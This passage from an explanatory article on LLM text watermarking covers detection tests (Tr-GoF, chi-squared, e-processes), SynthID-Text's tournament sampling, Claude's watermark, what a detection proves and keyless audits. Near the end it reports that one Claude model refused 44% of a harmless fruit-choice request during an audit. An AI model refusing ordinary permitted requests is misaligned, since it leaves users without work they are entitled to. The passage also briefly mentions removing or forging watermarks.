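The experiments are better evidence for practical use. On unedited OPT-1.3B text at a temperature of 0.1, the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30% of 400-token passages, half as many as the existing rules did. It also missed fewer texts after random edits at low temperatures, and after translation into French and back. At higher temperatures the advantage mostly disappeared. At 0.7, nearly every method reached a 1% miss rate with about 50 unedited tokens, and Aaronson's score did slightly better than Tr-GoF on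 edited text.

Li and colleagues also measured how much of a text they could change at random before each test stopped flagging it, averaging the results over 100 poems that OPT-1.3B was prompted to recite. With substitutions, the limit was 39.5% of tokens for Tr-GoF, 38.0% for Aaronson's score, 33.9% for the derived score with Δ = 0.1 and 25.0% for log r. The derived score, which is the worst-case optimal rule, therefore tolerated fewer substitutions than Aaronson's older score, which it was meant to improve on.

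### Other goodness-of-fit tests

Tr-GoF is one of many tests that compare a set of values with an expected distribution. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* compares Tr-GoF with seven classical tests of this kind on the Gumbel-max, inverse transform and SynthID-Text watermarks. The chi-squared test, for example, divides the range into equal bins and compares the count in each with the expected count. The Anderson–Darling test compares the whole distribution and gives extra weight to both ends.

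The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts missed at a temperature of 0.3, averaged over OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B.

| Test | Gumbel-max, 200 tokens | Gumbel-max, 400 tokens | Inverse transform, 200 tokens | Inverse transform, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing rule | 18.5 | 15.1 | 38.7 | 27.1 |
| Tr-GoF | 21.0 | 5.7 | 51.0 | 12.1 |
| Anderson–Darling | 15.5 | 4.9 | 33.6 | 9.3 |
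| Chi-squared | 18.5 | 2.9 | 21.8 | 3.6 |

Tr-GoF did worse than the best existing rule at 200 tokens and much better at 400. The chi-squared test, which dates from 1900, beat Tr-GoF in every column of the results table. At a temperature of 0.7, all the methods missed fewer than 3% of texts from these two watermarks.

Part of the gain in power at low temperatures comes from repetition. When a model repeats itself, the same pivotal statistics recur, and a goodness-of-fit test detects the resulting clumps. Repetitive human writing can produce clumps too, so relying on them risks false positives. The false positive rate on human texts in the comparison ranged from 0.4% to 1.5% for Gumbel-max, but those texts were ordinary prose from C4, and song lyrics or boilerplate contracts would be a harder test. A fairer comparison would remove the repeats before testing.

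### Checking text as it arrives

The tests so far assume that the verifier checks a text once, at a fixed length. A platform that scans text as it arrives may want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Running a 5% test after every token would push the false positive rate above 5%, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. If an unwatermarked text went on forever, the usual test would certainly flag it eventually.

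Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) address this problem with e-processes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is never negative. On unwatermarked text, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the verifier decides to stop. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 1/α on such text is at most α. A verifier who flags the text when the value reaches 100 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1% over the whole stream, however often they look, which is why the method is called "anytime-valid".

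With the optimal Gumbel-max score for Δ = 0.1, for example, the verifier multiplies the running value by U^(1/9) + U^9 for each token. This factor averages exactly 1 when U is evenly spread. A U of 0.99 multiplies the value by about 1.91, and a U of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.93. If every step of a watermarked text has the worst distribution, (0.9, 0.1), the logarithm of the running value grows by about 0.031 per token, so the value takes roughly 150 tokens to reach 100.

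Because the e-process allows stopping at any time, it needs more tokens than a fixed-length test. By a normal approximation, a fixed-length test with the same score and the same 1% false positive rate would detect half of these texts at about 80 tokens. The fixed-length test is better for an essay that arrives complete, while the e-process suits a stream with no natural end.

Repeated phrases can also break the anytime guarantee. Once the verifier has seen a statistic, a repeat of it is no longer random, so a high value could multiply the evidence each time it recurs. With Gumbel-max, the verifier can avoid this by multiplying by 1 whenever the same window and token recur.

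## Watermarks in use and what they show about where a text came from

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it since 2 August 2026. The duty is qualified by technical feasibility, cost, the type of content and the state of the art (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026). A watermark is one way to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking, but their signing does not show which method each company uses for text.

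Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models with SynthID-Text since 2024. OpenAI also built a text watermark, probably the Gumbel-max prototype mentioned earlier, but decided not to release it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists concerns that OpenAI raised in 2024: people could easily remove the mark, even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag a lot of text at scale, and the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. In August 2026, according to Information Age, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its provenance signals to text, but gave no method or date.

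The same month, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, part of a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by Aaronson. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including some released long before the law took effect. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the default temperature, top_p or top_k (the last two restrict the model to its most likely tokens). The watermark applies worldwide, and users cannot turn it off.

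### How SynthID-Text picks a token

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It hashes the key and the last few tokens (four in the published experiments) to give every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1 for each round. It then draws candidates from the model's next-token distribution, so a likely token can appear many times.

The software pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first score in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares their second scores, and so on until one token remains. Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate each token's probability of winning without drawing them all.

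Suppose a token has probability P before a round and score g in that round, and let G be the total probability of all tokens that score 1. After the round, the token's probability is

P(1 + g − G).

If two tokens are equally likely and only one scores 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 75%. But g and G each average one half over the pseudorandom scores, so the token's average probability is still P. The scores in each round are independent, so the same argument works for any number of rounds and the watermark is unbiased. The argument holds only when each match has two candidates. Larger matches strengthen the watermark but change the average probabilities.

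### What carries over from the Penn framework

The Penn approach to controlling false positives applies directly to SynthID-Text because the tournament scores are pivotal, meaning that in text written without the key, each score is a fair coin flip however likely the token was. The basic SynthID-Text test averages the scores, which is equivalent to adding them. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, unwatermarked text gives 6,000 coin flips, and their total has a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of about 39. A total above about 3,064 would occur by chance 5% of the time, as long as the verifier counts repeated contexts only once.

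According to *TextSeal* (2026), a test of this kind is easier to defend in legal settings than the Bayesian detector that Google DeepMind also developed for SynthID-Text. Anthropic has not disclosed how its detector scores text, so whether it uses the Penn rules is not publicly known.

The optimal scores and efficiency rates do not carry over, because Li, Ruan and colleagues derived them from the distribution of U in Gumbel-max text. A single tournament round is easy to analyse. By the formula above, the winning token's score averages

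1/2 + (1 − ΣP²)/4,

where ΣP² is the sum of the squared token probabilities. This is 0.625 for two equally likely tokens, 0.545 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 when one token is certain. ΣP² is convex, so the worst distribution in the Δ-regular class is again a corner. For Δ = 0.1, one round has an efficiency rate of about 0.004, compared with 0.029 for the optimal Gumbel-max score.

More rounds add evidence, but each one uses up some of the remaining randomness, so later rounds add less. A worst-case theorem for 30 rounds would have to account for the joint distribution of all the scores and find the best weight for each. Dathathri and colleagues proposed a weighted score that favours the early rounds. It detects more watermarked text than the plain average at the same false positive rate, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025).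 *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the signal per layer must fall in all existing unbiased multilayer watermarks, and reports that weakening each layer can improve overall detection.

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, a paper from the Penn group, tests SynthID-Text experimentally, using scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of coin flips. False positive rates on human text stayed between 0.9% and 1.4%, against a target of 1%. At a temperature of 0.3, the best existing rule missed 58.8% of watermarked 200-token texts and 44.4% of 400-token texts, far more than for Gumbel-max. The chi-squared test reduced these figures to 36.4% and 10.4%. At a temperature of 0.7, the best existing rule missed less than 3%. The paper also tries a version of the Penn worst-case rule on SynthID-Text but contains no theorems about it. Dathathri and colleagues,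 using different models and settings, found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel-max.

### Where there is little to detect

The theory predicts the limits that Anthropic describes. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Much code is similarly constrained. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection on code was near chance. The watermark lowered code correctness by three percentage points on one model and did not measurably lower it on the other. On prose, it affected quality no more than a change of random seed did.

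Proofreading also leaves a weak signal. Claude generates the whole corrected text, but it copies nearly all the words, and copying involves almost no choice. Suppose 400 freely chosen tokens would put the total score 10 standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. If only 20 of the 400 are free choices, the expected excess is about half a standard deviation, far too small to detect reliably. Anthropic says that translations do carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word in them.

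### What a detection proves

A positive result is evidence against the hypothesis that the text has no connection to the key. A model using that key probably generated some of the words, but the result does not show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that uses Claude only to clean up or translate its own press release, which could still end up carrying the watermark. Anthropic accepts that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

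The probability that an accused person is innocent depends on how many of the tested texts are watermarked, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays, of which 100 are watermarked, with a test that detects 90% of watermarks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 90 watermarked essays and 99 others, so more than half of the flagged students will have submitted unwatermarked work. Anthropic says its key makes it possible to assign a probability that Claude generated a text. Calculating that probability requires both the text's score and an estimate of how common Claude-generated texts are.

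A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a language model could still have written the text. The text might come from another company's model, which would have a different key, or from a Claude model before Anthropic added the watermark. Someone might have paraphrased the model's output, or the text might be too short or predictable to test.

### Estimating the watermarked share

Many documents mix human and machine writing, and a teacher may care more about how much of an essay came from a model than whether any of it did. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, asked when a verifier can estimate that share. Xiang Li, Qi Long and Weijie Su worked on both this paper and the original Penn paper.

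With green-red lists, the share of watermarked tokens is not identifiable, meaning that different shares can produce the same data. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 60% of the tokens in a long text are green. Perhaps 20% of the tokens are watermarked and all of those are green, or half are watermarked and 70% of those are green. More text would not help the verifier distinguish these cases, because the verifier doesn't know how strongly the watermark favoured green at each step. The data do rule out shares below 20%, since watermarked tokens can't be more than 100% green.

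Gumbel-max and the inverse transform watermark have continuous pivotal statistics, which make the share of watermarked tokens identifiable if no token is completely certain. For Gumbel-max, very low values of the statistic, U, come almost entirely from unwatermarked tokens. In unwatermarked text, 10% of values are below 0.1, compared with 1% in watermarked text if every step offers two equally likely tokens. If 6% of the values in a document are below 0.1, a first estimate of the watermarked share is 1 − 0.06/0.10, or 40%. This ignores the few low values from watermarked tokens. Allowing for them at the 1% rate gives (0.10 − 0.06)/(0.10 − 0.01), or about 44%.

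In practice, the verifier doesn't know that 1% figure, so Li, Wen and colleagues estimate it from watermarked text generated by a comparable open model. Their best estimator also uses all the values of U, weighted to minimise the estimator's variance. They prove that its error shrinks with text length at the best possible rate when the open model is a close enough match.

The identifiability result is less useful for predictable text. If the model gives its top token a probability of 99%, low values of U are nearly as common with the watermark as without it. They become half as common only below about 10⁻²⁹, and a verifier will never see a value that small.

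In simulations with a million tokens, the best estimator's average error was about 0.1 percentage points. When three open models generated text with the Gumbel-max watermark from news-like prompts, the error was 0.4 to 0.5 points at a temperature of 1 and 2.6 to 7.5 points at 0.7. An existing method that labels each token separately was off by 8 to 26 points. These tests used 500 documents per setting, and pooling them probably explains the smallest errors. For a single 500-token document like the example above, even the best estimator would have a standard error of about 7 points.

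The estimate measures the share of pivotal statistics that still carry the watermark. After editing, this may be lower than the share of words that came from the model. Li and colleagues did not analyse SynthID-Text. With one round and scores of 0 or 1, SynthID-Text would have the same problem as green-red lists, but the scores from 30 rounds contain more information.

A verifier can also put a lower confidence bound on the watermarked share of any chosen passage, using a method from *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The method works for unbiased schemes, including Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text. It transforms each token's statistic so that it is equally likely to be positive or negative in unwatermarked text. It uses the sizes of the transformed values to help locate where the watermark is concentrated, but the test relies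 on their signs. The false positive guarantee therefore holds even if the model of where the watermark clusters is wrong.

The bounds hold for every possible selection of tokens at once, so a reader can look for the most suspicious paragraph and then test it without overstating the evidence. The researchers tried the method on a 5,454-token report that combined excerpts from a real account of a database outage with lightly edited text from a watermarked model. A reader of that report could select several passages supporting the same recommendation and get a bound for them together.

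### Who can check

All these methods require the key, or access to a detector run by someone who has it. Anthropic offers text detection only as a private preview, though it says it plans to expand access. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and some businesses. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check the signed metadata in a file. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the EU code commits signatories to a detection system that the public can use. The open-source SynthID-Text software cannot detect Claude's or Gemini's watermarks because it does not come with their keys.

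There is good reason to keep the key secret, because someone who had it could edit a text until the watermark disappeared or write a text that would falsely test positive. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the threshold, the false positive rate or the treatment of repeated phrases. Nor can they confirm Anthropic's statement that the watermark does not identify users, because no outside test could rule out the use of a different key for each customer. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could use such keys to trace a text by seeing which one matched.

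Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for Claude's watermark without the key. Because the watermark should favour different words after different runs of tokens, Desyatirikov asked models to write a 40-digit number in a sentence and then choose one of four fruits, changing only the number's last digit. In September 2026, the frequency of the most popular fruit varied by 57 percentage points across the digits for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked, but by only 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5, which were not yet on the list. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the plan fixed in advance. The frequency also varied by 59 points for an open model without a watermark.

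Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the other two models as watermarked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points. There were no refusals, and the pattern was very similar to Fable's. Desyatirikov concluded that a keyed watermark was the most plausible explanation, though only Anthropic's detector could confirm that Fable's responses were marked. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect. The caveat about non-default settings does not explain this, because the audit used the defaults.
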